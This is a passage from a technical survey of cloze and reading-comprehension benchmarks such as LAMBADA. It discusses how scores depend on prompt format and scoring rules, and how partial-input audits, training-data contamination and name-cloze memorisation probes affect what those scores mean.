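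The last row is more doubtful. One item ends "Someone is to blame for what happened to ___". The model answered "her", which fits the sentence, and banning stop words changed the answer to the correct "Vivienne". The ban works because LAMBADA's filter rarely lets a pronoun through, so it gives the model information about how people built the test, not a better understanding of the passage. The six-point gap between the last two rows is probably a fair estimate of how much this information raises the score.

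Models that choose their answers from the passage also kept improving, mostly by keeping better track of people. In *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding*, Cheng and Erk (2020) trained a model with 2.6 million trainable parameters partly to recognise coreference. It averaged 63.71% over four runs, slightly above GPT-2. On the development set, the coreference training raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.0% when the answer was a person's name, and from 54.2% to 54.9% when it was not a name of any kind. On the 21 items that Chu and colleagues had marked as needing coreference, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 62%, but 21 items are too few for a precise estimate.

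*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on the task. The model scored 76.2% with no solved examples and 86.4% with several, written as fill-in-the-blank questions from which it could infer that the answer was exactly one word. With only one example it scored 72.5%, possibly because one was not enough to show the pattern. The smallest model in the family scored almost 20 points lower with this format than without it.

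The examples may have taught the model more than the length of the answer. In the first of the two that the researchers print, Alice visits her friend, and the answer is Bob, who is named in the previous sentence. A model that sees several examples like this can learn that the answer is often a name from the text. This is the case for about half of LAMBADA, again because of how its passages were filtered.

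GPT-3's 86.4% is about the same as the 86% that Chu and colleagues measured for one person. Taken at face value, the score means GPT-3 had caught up with people by 2020, but its developers also found that a significant minority of LAMBADA seemed to be in its training data.

| Year | System | What it could answer, or what it was told | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best language model | Any word | 0.1% |
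| 2017 | Gated-Attention Reader with added features | Words from the passage | 49.0% |
| 2018 | Universal Transformer | Any word | 19% |
| 2018 | Universal Transformer | Words from the passage | 56.3% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Any word | 52.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | No stop words | 63.2% |
| 2020 | Cheng and Erk's reader | Words from the passage | 63.7% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Any word, no examples | 76.2% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Solved examples with a blank | 86.4% |
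| 2022 | U-PaLM, 540 billion parameters | Any word, no examples | 80.5% |

### Marking down the obvious word

A different kind of help came from Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*. They thought that language models pay too much attention to the last few words, so they ran each model twice, once on the whole text and once on only the last *k* tokens. (For these models a token is a word or a piece of one.) They then scored each possible next word *w* as

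log *p*(*w* | whole text) + α log *p*(*w* | last *k* tokens)

A negative α lowers a word's score if the nearby words alone make it likely. For a GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters, the best setting, α = −0.5 with the last 11 tokens, raised accuracy from 57.3% to 73.5%. The largest GPT-3 model needed a much smaller correction, α = −0.2 with the last three tokens. Whitammer and colleagues take this as a sign that bigger models make better use of distant text.

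That interpretation is plausible, and the same method improved most of the scores on 15 other test sets. But results on LAMBADA make the method look better than it is. LAMBADA excludes every item whose answer got more than a very low probability from four language models, so the remaining answers are words that the nearby text does not suggest. Lowering the probability of words that the nearby text does suggest would raise the score even of a model that balanced near and distant text perfectly. Some of the 16 points must come from this effect, and the experiment doesn't show how many.

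Scores from different papers may not be comparable because the rules for a correct answer vary. Whitammer and colleagues came close to OpenAI's published GPT-2 results only by counting an answer as correct if its last token was right. Researchers now usually require the whole word. In *Voltic* (2026), for example, an answer counts only if the model predicts every token.

### Scores that depend on the copy of the text

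Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt and the formatting of the passages. The official LAMBADA files are all in lower case, with punctuation split off from the words, while OpenAI used a version with ordinary capitals and spacing. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) compares the two versions on T0, a model trained on many tasks phrased as written instructions. T0 scored 18.7% on the official text, 27.8% with a fill-in-the-blank prompt like GPT-3's, and 40.5% with both that prompt and OpenAI's version of the text. A GPT-3 model of similar size had scored 72.5%. T0's developers gave up on the comparison and left LAMBADA out of their evaluation.

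*Context-level Language Modeling by Learning Predictive Context Embeddings* (2025) reports that a small GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 74 on OpenAI's version and 302 on the standard one. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Capital letters may explain part of the gap, since nearly half of the answers are names and lower-case text doesn't show which words in the passage are names.

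A LAMBADA score therefore means little unless you know the version of the text, the set of words the model could choose from, the number of examples it was given, and the rule for marking an answer correct. A difference in any of these can easily put two systems ten points apart even if they read equally well.

After GPT-3, developers of large models mostly reported results without examples, and progress looks slow on that measure. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) lists 74.5% for DeepMind's Gopher, 77.2% for its Chinchilla and 77.9% for Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. U-PaLM, which is PaLM with a little further training, reached 80.5%. *GLM-130B* (2022) claims a record of 80.2%, also without examples. GPT-3 gained ten points when it was given solved examples, which suggests that these models could read better than their scores imply and were losing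 points by predicting words that did not end the sentence.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still describes LAMBADA as widely used. Researchers now use it mainly to compare ways of building and training models, so the newest scores come from much smaller models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), models with 130 to 520 million parameters score between about 33% and 60%, depending on their size and training. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) compares five ways of turning words into numbers in a model with about 1.7 billion parameters. The conventional version scored 47.7% and the others between 42.3% and 44.5%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points.

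These scores are lower than GPT-2's 52.66% from 2019, but that doesn't mean language models have become worse at reading. The models are experiments, trained on 100 billion tokens to settle one design question, and nobody tuned them or their instructions for this test. A gap of three to five points between versions trained and scored in the same way is still informative. A score near 86% for one of the strongest models of 2026 would be much less informative, since GPT-3 had already reached that level six years earlier.

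### The target sentence alone

Nobody appears to have published a score for a strong language model that saw only LAMBADA's target sentences. Such a score would be the most direct test of whether the guard still works, because the ten people in step 3 tested only whether humans could guess the missing word from its sentence alone.

The closest published results are indirect. The 2016 n-gram model used only the last few words and scored 0.1%, but the automatic filter had already removed the items that such models can solve. Whitammer and colleagues computed predictions from the last few tokens for each item but published only the accuracy of the combined score.

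There are two reasons to expect a low result. Almost half of the answers are names, and a sentence such as "And Polish, to boot," said ___ contains nothing that points to Gabriel rather than Heather or Flannery, the other two people in the passage. A model that reliably supplied such names from the sentence alone would almost certainly have seen the novel. For the common nouns and verbs, the ten people had 30 guesses in total for each word. None of them guessed "dancing" for "Aside from writing, I've always loved ___", and a model would have to rank it first.

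The Children's Book Test gives a reason for doubt, because the LSTM beat people at guessing verbs from one sentence after training on only 98 books. On names and common nouns, which make up 85% of LAMBADA's answers, the same LSTM did about ten points worse than people. Modern language models were trained on far more text, and the 2015 scores don't show whether they still trail people on nouns. The experiment would be easy to run, since it needs only the 5,153 test items with everything before the target sentence deleted.

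## Testing the benchmark by withholding part of the input

Giving a model LAMBADA's target sentences without their passages would be one part of a larger audit that suits any cloze benchmark. The auditor runs the same model on four versions of the same questions:

1. *Full input*: the passage, the target sentence and the candidate list.
2. *Question only*: the target sentence and the candidates, without a usable passage.
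3. *Passage only*: the passage and the candidates, without the right target sentence.
4. *Shortened context*: the target sentence and candidates with only part of the passage.

The auditor then compares each score with the chance score. On the Berbatov question, a model that knows who played for Bulgaria can answer correctly from the question alone. A model that always picks the player the match report mentions most often gives the same answer with or without the question. The shortened-context run would show whether a model needs the whole match report or only the lines about a possible move.

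### How Kaushik and Lipton corrupted the inputs

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran most of these tests on five datasets. Few earlier papers had reported how well a program could do without the question or without the passage.

The networks of the time expected both a passage and a question, and the Gated-Attention Reader picks its answer from the words of the passage. Kaushik and Lipton therefore replaced the part they wanted to withhold with uninformative text instead of removing it. For the passage-only version, they gave each passage a randomly chosen question but kept its original answer. For the question-only version, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them.

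| Test | Chance | Full input | Question only | Passage only | Full minus better partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | about 4% | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% | 39.5 |
| Who-did-What | 32% | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% | 14.8 |
| Who-did-What, relaxed training set | 32% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 18.5 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 10% | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% | 24.3 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 10% | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% | 16.7 |

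Two gaps in the last column differ from those Kaushik and Lipton published. They print 17.5 for names and 15.6 for relaxed Who-did-What, but their scores give 24.3 and 18.5. The correction for names matters because the printed gaps make names and nouns look similar. The corrected gaps agree with the human results of Hill and colleagues, whose volunteers gained 30 points on names and 17 on nouns from having the story.

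CNN has the largest gap. Its passage-only score is close to the 33.2% from always picking the most frequent entity, so the network probably learned little more than which entities appear often and which appear early.

The question-only score of 25.6% is harder to explain. CNN's markers mean nothing outside their article, so a program without the article should score little more than 4%. Kaushik and Lipton do not say how often each candidate appeared in the gibberish. If it repeated each candidate as often as the article did, the network could still count mentions. Anyone who copies the method should insert every candidate the same number of times.

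Who-did-What does worse, with a passage-only score 20 points above chance despite baseline suppression. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the network memorised facts about particular people, which they take as support for replacing names with markers. The network may also have learned to combine the suppressed baselines. Repeating the passage-only run with markers would help to separate the two explanations, because markers would only stop the network from using memorised facts.

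On the Children's Book Test, the question alone gives a higher score than the story alone. Without the story, the network scored 50.6% on names, close to the 52.0% scored by people who saw only the target sentence and higher than 16 of the 19 results that Hill and colleagues had reported for names. For verbs and prepositions, Kaushik and Lipton ran only a key-value memory network, a simpler design that stores the words around each candidate and looks for the best match. It did slightly better without the story than with it, scoring 55.7% against 52.5% on verbs and 56.9% against 55.2% on prepositions.

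These gaps do not directly measure reading, because a program with the full input can use background knowledge on some questions and clues in the passage on others. Corrected for guessing, the network's question-only score on Who-did-What corresponds to solving about 14% of the questions, and its passage-only score to about 30%. If these were all different questions, a program that used both shortcuts and guessed the rest would score 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.32, or 62%. Reading would then account for only five of the 67 points the network scored with the full input. The same calculation for names in the Children's Book Test gives 81%, more than the network scored with the full input. These are extreme cases, since both shortcuts surely solve some of the same questions, but only results for individual questions can show how much the shortcuts overlap.

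### Is one sentence of the story enough?

Kaushik and Lipton also tested a network on shortened passages from the Children's Book Test. Each passage has 20 sentences and is followed by a target sentence. They conclude that a program needs only the 20th sentence to predict about as accurately as with all 20. The network saw the target sentence whether it was given the full passage or only the last sentence.

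| Word removed | All 20 sentences | 20th sentence only |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Common nouns | 31.6% | 24.8% |
| Verbs | 48.8% | 45.0% |
| Prepositions | 34.1% | 37.9% |

The claim fails for common nouns, where removing 19 of the story's sentences lowers the score by almost seven points. For names, the scores with and without those sentences match only because the network was too weak to use the story. It got 22.6% with the whole story, whereas always picking the most frequent candidate gets 33.5%.

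The Gated-Attention Reader scored 24 points higher on names when given the passage, so the story clearly helps a program that can use it. But the program may not need all 20 sentences, since the gain could come mostly from the last two or three. Kaushik and Lipton did not test this by running it on only the last sentence, the last five and the last ten.

Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PRELUDE*, ran a more informative version of this test on questions about whole novels. A search program used each question and its answer to find 20 relevant excerpts, and GPT-4o then chose the most useful one. On DetectiveQA, a four-option test about detective stories, GPT-4o scored 50.5% without any text, 55.2% with the best excerpt and 73.3% with all 20, so the text helped a lot but one excerpt provided little of the gain. On the multiple-choice part of InfBench, one excerpt did almost as well as 20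 (84% against 85%), but GPT-4o already scored 77% without any text, which left little room for improvement. The study sampled only about 100 questions from each test, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

### Shortcuts that need both parts

SQuAD consists of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Kaushik and Lipton's network scored an F1 of 79.1% with the full input, 4.0% with only the question and 14.8% with only the passage. They call SQuAD unusually carefully designed and think CNN is the best designed of the cloze tests they ran.

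Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, cite the SQuAD verdict as an example of an unsafe inference, because a shortcut may use both parts of the input at once, and then testing either part alone will not reveal it. They demonstrated this on SNLI, where a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They added one code word to each sentence, so that the pair A and B meant "follows", A and F meant "contradicts", and A and D meant "neither", for example. A program that sees one code word can only guess, while a program that sees both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

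They also found such a pattern in the real data. BERT scored 88.3% on the full input and 70.1% when it saw only the second sentence. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so with one extra word BERT solved 15% of the questions that had seemed to need the whole input. In one case, BERT saw only the word "camera" from the first sentence and correctly decided that "The young boy is crying" contradicted that sentence.

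Word-distance matching is an obvious shortcut on cloze tests. It compares the question with the article, so it needs both, and it scores 50.9% on CNN, far above either run that withholds one of them. CNN's large gap between full and partial input is therefore good evidence against shortcuts that use only the question or only the article, but it is no evidence against word matching.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, looked for ways to answer questions using the passage and very little of the question itself. In one example, the question is when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system. The paragraph contains a single date, so a program given the paragraph and only the word "When" from the question can find the answer.

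They call a question *hard* if it meets two conditions:

- A network that sees the passage but only the first two words of the question scores nothing on it.
- The answer does not appear in the passage sentence that shares the most words with the question, not counting very common words.

All other questions are *easy*. The split was applied to 12 datasets, and the table shows four of them. The questions in MCTest and MCScript are about short stories, and those in RACE come from English exams.

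| Test | Chance | All questions | Hard questions | Share of questions that are hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | – | 77.2% | 45.2% | 15.7% |
| RACE | 25% | 42.7% | 23.5% | 58.8% |
| MCScript | 50% | 75.5% | 28.7% | 27.1% |
| MCTest | 25% | 34.3% | 4.3% | 62.4% |

In SQuAD, 76% of the answers are in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The question-only and passage-only runs had not revealed this shortcut.

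The scores fall below chance because the split removes every question the network answered correctly when given only two words of the question. On MCTest, the network scored 33.9% with two words and 34.3% with the whole question, so it was probably giving mostly the same answers. The split therefore removes nearly all of its successes, including lucky guesses. Scores on the remaining hard questions are fair only for a model that wasn't used to select them.

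To check how the easy and hard questions differed, Sugawara and colleagues read 30 of each from all 12 datasets. In 10 datasets, the easy questions more often needed only word matching, and the hard ones more often needed outside knowledge. But some hard questions were flawed. In one set of science questions, 30% of the hard sample had no answer in the text, compared with 3% of the easy sample. They advise against deleting the easy questions to make a harder test, since that may create new biases.

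They did not run the split on CNN, the Children's Book Test, Who-did-What or LAMBADA, though they list all four as suitable. It would need one change, because the opening words of a target sentence do not indicate the kind of answer the way "when" does in a question. The words beside the blank, such as "producer" in the Clarkson question, are a better equivalent.

### Measuring one question at a time

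A benchmark-wide score can't tell a builder which questions to repair. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2023), in *"World Knowledge" in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, propose two measures for single questions. Both use *entropy*, which is a measure of how undecided a model is. If the model gives option *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The *effective number of options* is 2 to the power *H*, where *H* is the entropy of the probabilities a model assigns to the options without seeing the passage. It ranges from 1, when the model puts all the probability on one option, to the total number of options, when it gives them equal probability. The *information gained from the passage* is the entropy without the passage minus the entropy with it. Liusie and colleagues call this an approximation of mutual information.

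One of their questions asks for the name of Mina's sister. If two of the four options are men's names, a model without the passage gives each of the two women's names a probability of one half, so the entropy is 1 bit and the effective number of options is 2. If the passage makes the answer certain, the entropy falls to 0, a gain of 1 bit. With four women's names, the model would start at 2 bits and four effective options, and the passage would supply 2 bits. The question about the Mr. ___ who "had exaggerated matters a little" has the same flaw, with ten options but only about two effective ones.

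The gain can also be negative. Suppose general knowledge makes a model 90% sure of one of two options, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the passage describes an unusual case that leaves the model evenly divided, the entropy rises to 1 bit and the gain is −0.53 bits. Such a question may still be a good one, because the passage contradicts what the model would otherwise have assumed.

Liusie and colleagues tested the measures on three four-option reading tests, training one set of models with the passage and another without it. On RACE++, an extended version of RACE, the models scored 85.0% with the passage and 57.3% without it. The measures also identified questions that people could answer without reading. Three graduate students, answering without the passage, got 92% right on the 100 questions with the fewest effective options and 32% on the 100 with the most. In a further test, the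 passage raised the students' accuracy by about 70 points on the questions with the highest gain and by less than 25 on those with the lowest.

Neither measure takes account of the correct answer, which is a weakness when they are used as a filter. A model that is certain of a wrong answer has an effective number of options of 1, the same as a model that is certain of the right one. *Pointwise V-information*, from *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), avoids this by comparing the probabilities that two models, one trained with the input and one without, give to the correct answer. The simplest precaution is to report the model's accuracy beside the effective number of options.

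Liusie and colleagues also trained models on the passage and options without the question. These scored 68.2% on RACE++, well above the 57.3% for models given only the question and options. On ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, they scored 68.4%, and adding the question raised that only to 69.8%. The question probably adds little because many logic questions use stock wording, such as asking what would weaken an argument, and the options make clear what is being asked. So a high score without the question doesn't always mean the test was built carelessly. In a cloze test, however, the target sentence is supposed to decide which candidate is right, so a high score without it would be a serious flaw.

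### Running the audit on a current language model

A present-day language model accepts a prompt with no passage. For the question-only run, the auditor can therefore delete the passage rather than replace it with gibberish, and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. For the passage-only run, it's better to remove the target sentence and ask which candidate is most likely to be the answer to a question about the passage. Kaushik and Lipton's network could learn in training that the shuffled questions were useless, but a model without that training may try to answer a mismatched question.

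*Hidden in the Haystack* (2025), a study of how models find facts in long texts, adds two controls that suit the shortened-context run. One gives models only the text that contains the answer, and the other gives them only the distracting text around it. A low score on the answer text alone shows the model has trouble with the question itself, not just with the length of the passage. A score above chance on the distracting text alone means it contains clues to the answer.

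Models often decline to answer when part of the input is missing, and the score can depend heavily on how the auditor counts those refusals. Suppose a model can answer 20 of 100 four-option questions without the passage and refuses the other 80. It scores 20% if refusals count as wrong, 100% if they are left out, and about 40% if it has to guess. Only the last figure is comparable with the 25% chance score. Balepur and colleagues, who gave models only the options, sensibly asked for an answer by "any strategy necessary". *RECON* (2026), a test of memory over long texts, instead invited models to abstain and counted abstentions as failures. That suits its aim of finding questions that models know the answers to, but the resulting score can't be compared with chance.

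The chance score may need to account for a fixed reply that is often correct. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four OLMo models, without seeing the paragraph, answered 2–6% of questions correctly on the original SQuAD and 52–56% on its successor, SQuAD 2.0. SQuAD 2.0 includes many questions with no answer in the paragraph, and the prompt told the models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. A model that always gave that reply would score about 50% on the standard development set, so the models had almost certainly not learned that much more about SQuAD 2.0.

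Prompting alone tends to underestimate how much a partial input reveals about the answer, as Chandak and colleagues found with answer options. An auditor with the resources should therefore also train a model on the partial inputs. The model should have the same chance to reason in every run. Balepur and colleagues compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning in 36 pairings of model and test. Reasoning raised the score on the full input in about 25 pairings, but raised the score on the options alone in only 15. For some smaller models on a hard graduate-level test, the full-input and options-only scores were close until the models reasoned.

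An auditor who deletes questions that a model can answer without the passage has to use a different model to test the questions that remain. *RECON* dropped questions that at least two of three models answered correctly without the text, then reported the same three models' no-text scores on the remaining questions. It rightly describes those scores as biased downwards, since these models had mostly failed the questions that were kept.

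Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2026) published one of the fullest recent audits in *LongSocialBench*. Their benchmark has 1,462 four-option questions about complete online discussions, which are typically 73,000 tokens long. They averaged the scores of 18 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.

| What the models saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Options only | 31.5% |
| Title and opening post, without the replies | 35.4% |
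| Question, without the discussion | 38.0% |
| Discussion with the comments in random order | 40.4% |
| Everything | 43.9% |
| People, with everything | 72.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the wording of the questions and options is not enough to solve the benchmark. That is true of a score near the human one, but the table is less reassuring about the models' own scores. Chance is 25%, and the average model scored 19 points above chance with the discussion and 13 points above without it, so reading added only six points. Strong models may have gained much more than the average, which is a reason to publish both scores for every model. The partial runs also used samples of the questions and left out replies without a clear answer, so differences of two or three points mean little.

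Yu and colleagues suggest a useful scale for comparing benchmarks, which is the share of the distance between chance and human performance that remains when the model has no text:

(human score − score without the text) / (human score − chance score)

For GPT-4o, this was 31% on InfBench's multiple-choice questions and 81% on their own benchmark. The same measure, applied to the Gated-Attention Reader's better partial scores, gives 61% for Who-did-What and 43% for the names in the Children's Book Test.

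### What a score above chance proves

A question-only score reliably above chance proves that the question and its candidates carry information about the answer but, as with options-only scores, not that the model relies on that information when it also has the passage. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this on sentence pairs like those in SNLI. The researchers took items that a model could solve from one part alone and edited the other part so that the right answer changed. Models trained on the full input still used the edited text successfully, even though the shortcut was common in their training data.

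*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a gap between full and partial scores equals gains minus losses. A gap of 15 points may mean that the passage helped with 15 questions in 100 and harmed none, or that it helped with 30 and led the model to a wrong answer on 15. In the second case the passage affected 45 questions, three times as many as the gap suggests, so the auditor should count both gains and losses.

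Scrambling the text is no more conclusive than removing it. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) describes tests that gave eight language models inputs with whole classes of words removed or the word order changed. A model that still answers correctly may be using a clue left in the altered text or remembering the item from its training, and its correct answer alone doesn't show which.

Editing the passage gives a more direct answer, and this is easy in a cloze test with names. In the story about Esther, the auditor can swap "Baxter" and "Cropper" throughout the passage without changing the target sentence. The man who exaggerated is now Cropper, so a model that follows the story will change its answer from Baxter to Cropper. A model that depends on the question and the candidate list will answer as before, because those are unchanged. A model that remembers the published book may also keep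 answering Baxter.

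## When the model may already have read the text

Benchmark designers in 2015 and 2016 could mostly ignore the risk that a model already knew the text, because the programs they tested learned nearly everything from the benchmark's own training data. For LAMBADA, Paperno and colleagues supplied 2,662 novels for training, about 203 million words, and kept them separate from the test novels.

That arrangement began to weaken almost immediately. *Embracing data abundance* (2016) offered developers training questions from copyright-free books, about a hundred times as many as some other reading tests supplied. Developers later trained language models on the web and on large collections of books. A benchmark builder can divide a set of novels into two halves but cannot control what text a developer collects. Nobody designed markers or obscure sources for a model that has already read the passage,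 perhaps with the missing word in place.

### What became of LAMBADA's novels

*Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) describes BookCorpus, the source of LAMBADA's passages, as 11,038 files containing at most 7,185 different books. They are free books of at least 20,000 words from Smashwords, a website where authors publish their own e-books. The "unpublished" novels were therefore already on the open web. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) found a few famous novels in a public copy of BookCorpus, including *Fifty Shades of Grey*, Diana Gabaldon's *Outlander* and Dan Brown's *The Lost Symbol*.

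A handful of bestsellers would have made little difference in 2016. But developers later trained language models, including OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, on BookCorpus, which contained the test novels.

Three groups of developers have searched their training data for LAMBADA's test items.

| Model | Text searched | What counts as a match | Matching items, of 5,153 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Its whole training corpus | A shared run of 13 words | 2,209 (43%) |
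| GLaM (2021) | Its training corpus | A shared run of words | 1,125 (22%) |
| T0 (2021) | C4, a collection of web pages | A shared run of 16 tokens | 15 (0.3%) |

OpenAI had meant to delete such overlaps before training GPT-3. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a bug let long documents such as books through, and retraining the model would have cost too much. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google model, reports half as many matches in a corpus of 1.6 trillion tokens, so the number seems to depend more on which books a developer included than on corpus size. Almost none of the novels' text turned up in C4, which holds web pages.

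*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the T0 paper, says that 57% of LAMBADA's test items appeared in GPT-3's training data, but 57% is the share that had no match. The paper also says that GPT-3 was trained on BookCorpus. A complete copy of BookCorpus should have matched nearly every item, so either GPT-3's data included only some of the novels or the partly working filter had removed the others.

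The overlap made little difference to GPT-3's score. The model got 86.9% of the matching items right and 86.0% of the rest, compared with 78.5% and 77.2% in the plain format without blanks. With this many items, chance could shift the gap by about two points either way, so the true advantage on matching items might be as large as three points. Even that would raise the total score by only a little over one point.

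T0 scored 32 points below a GPT-3 model of similar size, and T0's developers suspected this was at least partly because GPT-3 had trained on much of the test set. If exposure added one to three points on fewer than half of the items, it explains very little of that gap.

OpenAI's researchers note that this kind of comparison could miss an effect of memory. The matching items might happen to be harder, and memory might raise the score on them just enough to cancel the difference. They think this is unlikely because the gap was close to zero on so many benchmarks at once.

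ReCoRD, a cloze test on news articles, does show a gap. GPT-3 scored 90.3% on the 61% of questions that matched its training data and 88.2% on the others, a difference too large to be chance with 10,000 questions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) also lists ReCoRD as one of only two datasets on which a Google model did more than 1% worse on clean items than overall. The other was PIQA, a test of physical common sense. OpenAI had seen a similar drop on PIQA in a model 25 times smaller than GPT-3, which had much less capacity to memorise, and suspected that the matching questions were easier. The same could be true of ReCoRD.

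### What a match gives away

In many reading tests, overlap with a model's training data does little harm. More than 90% of the questions in SQuAD 2.0 matched something in GPT-3's training data, but in every case the researchers inspected, the data contained the paragraph and not the question-answer pair.

Cloze tests are more exposed, because the question is often a piece of the source text. In LAMBADA and the Children's Book Test, a model trained on the book was also trained on the target sentence, including the answer. OpenAI found the Children's Book Test almost entirely inside GPT-3's training data and dropped it. In CNN/Daily Mail, the questions are bullet points from the same web page as the article. T0's training tasks included writing summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, so its training data contained the same kind of bullet points with the names left in. These presumably came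 only from the training articles, but the example shows how easily a later project can reuse a benchmark's source material for another purpose.

Who-did-What is a little safer because its target sentence comes from a second article. To answer from memory, a model would need to have read that article too, or another report of the same event.

Developers of closed models rarely publish such searches, so outsiders have looked for other signs. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes a test based on the order of items in a benchmark file. That order is arbitrary, so a model that assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones has probably trained on the file. The researchers applied the test to five open models and eight benchmarks, including LAMBADA, and in most cases found no sign of contamination. This is good evidence that the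 models had not memorised the LAMBADA file, but the test cannot show whether they had trained on the novels its passages come from, because the novels do not follow the file's order.

Models can memorize novels. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports long, nearly word-for-word passages of books recovered from commercial models and, in a few cases, whole books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

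### Restoring a name from fifty words

Chang and colleagues used cloze questions to find out which books a model has memorized. They took 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020 and drew 100 passages from each. Each passage has 40 to 60 tokens and contains one person's name and no other names. They masked the name and told the model that it had seen the passage in training and must guess. In one passage, a narrator curses someone for not giving her a biography of the man she is about to interview. Nothing in the passage identifies this person, but GPT-4 correctly answered "Kate", from *Fifty Shades of Grey*.

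They call this test a *name cloze*. One of the researchers tried it without looking anything up and got 0%. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, scores 0.6%.

| Source of the passages | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *Anne of Green Gables* | 54% | 10% |
| *The Secret Garden* | 49% | 24% |
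| All 91 novels from before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| 95 bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 95 English-language novels from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |

Three of the four books named in the table are old children's books like those in the Children's Book Test. If GPT-4 can supply "Alice" from fifty words without a name, then replacing every name in a 20-sentence extract with a marker will not stop it from recognising the book. The model can work out which marker stands for Alice and answer from memory.

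The lower rows show that GPT-4 did only slightly better than the "Mary" baseline on most modern fiction, and LAMBADA's self-published novels would probably give similar results. These models date from 2023, and a stronger one may recognise more. Knowledge of famous books also affects guesses about other texts. When GPT-4 or ChatGPT guessed wrongly, it was several times more likely to offer a name associated with the books it knew best than one associated with the books it knew least.

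Recognising a book helps with some questions more than others. Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to date a novel from a 250-word passage. Its average error was 0.6 years for the tenth of books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least. They then asked how much time passes within a passage, which depends on the passage itself. GPT-4's estimates correlated more closely with human ones for the familiar books (0.50 against 0.27), but with so few books the difference could be due to chance, and it disappeared when they compared the top and bottom fifths. Most cloze blanks are more like the dating task, since the missing name is a fixed fact about the text.

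The name cloze has since become a screening tool. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in story worlds, used five probes to test whether any of its six models already knew each candidate story. One was a name cloze. The others asked the model to identify the work from its first 300 words, continue a 60-word extract exactly, predict the ending, and say whether it knew the title. The researchers kept a story only if no model showed knowledge of it. They checked every positive result by hand and traced each to another cause, such as easily guessed character names. They replaced one story because any model could guess its masked names.

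These probes can miss text the model was trained on. A model that cannot continue a 60-word extract on request may still assign the right name a higher probability because the chapter was in its training data.

### Swapping in other names

Markers such as ent381 also have a drawback for modern language models, which have learned from ordinary prose and rarely seen such markers in training. This did not matter in 2015, when networks trained on text full of them. Many benchmark builders now use realistic names instead. InfiniteBench, a 2024 benchmark of very long texts, replaces the names of the main characters in its novels, and LV-Eval, from the same year, replaces keywords and phrases in the text and the questions.

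Changing the names in a novel doesn't guarantee that a model must read it to answer questions about it. When Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on InfiniteBench, it answered most of the multiple-choice questions without seeing any text. Either it recognised the novels despite the new names, or the answer options made the correct answers too easy to guess.

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) measured the effect of renaming more directly. It tests whether models notice hostility behind polite words, using multiple-choice questions about scenes between characters. The researchers made two sets of pseudonyms and replaced names, aliases and titles consistently, keeping each character's rank and relationships. Two language models and a coding assistant checked the results, and the researchers dropped 17 of the 525 questions because they depended on a name or had a problem the checkers could not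 settle. On the remaining 508, four models lost 3.5 to 9.7 points, averaged over the two sets. A fifth, which the researchers had trained for the task, kept its score.

The dialogue and plot stayed the same, so a model could still recognise a scene from what people say in it. The drop therefore measures how much the models relied on the names, and their reliance on memory of the scenes may be greater.

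### Lost memory or unfamiliar names

A lower score after renaming has at least two possible causes. The model may no longer be able to use what it knew about the original person, or it may read less well when the text contains names it has rarely or never seen. Only the first is a sign that the original score was too high.

To tell them apart, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, trained three reading models on each of five question-answering datasets in which the answer is a phrase in the passage. When the answer to a test question was a person, organisation or place, they changed the name everywhere it appeared. They took the new names from the answers to other test questions, from databases of real names, or from random letters, so that Michael might become "Uqlcs".

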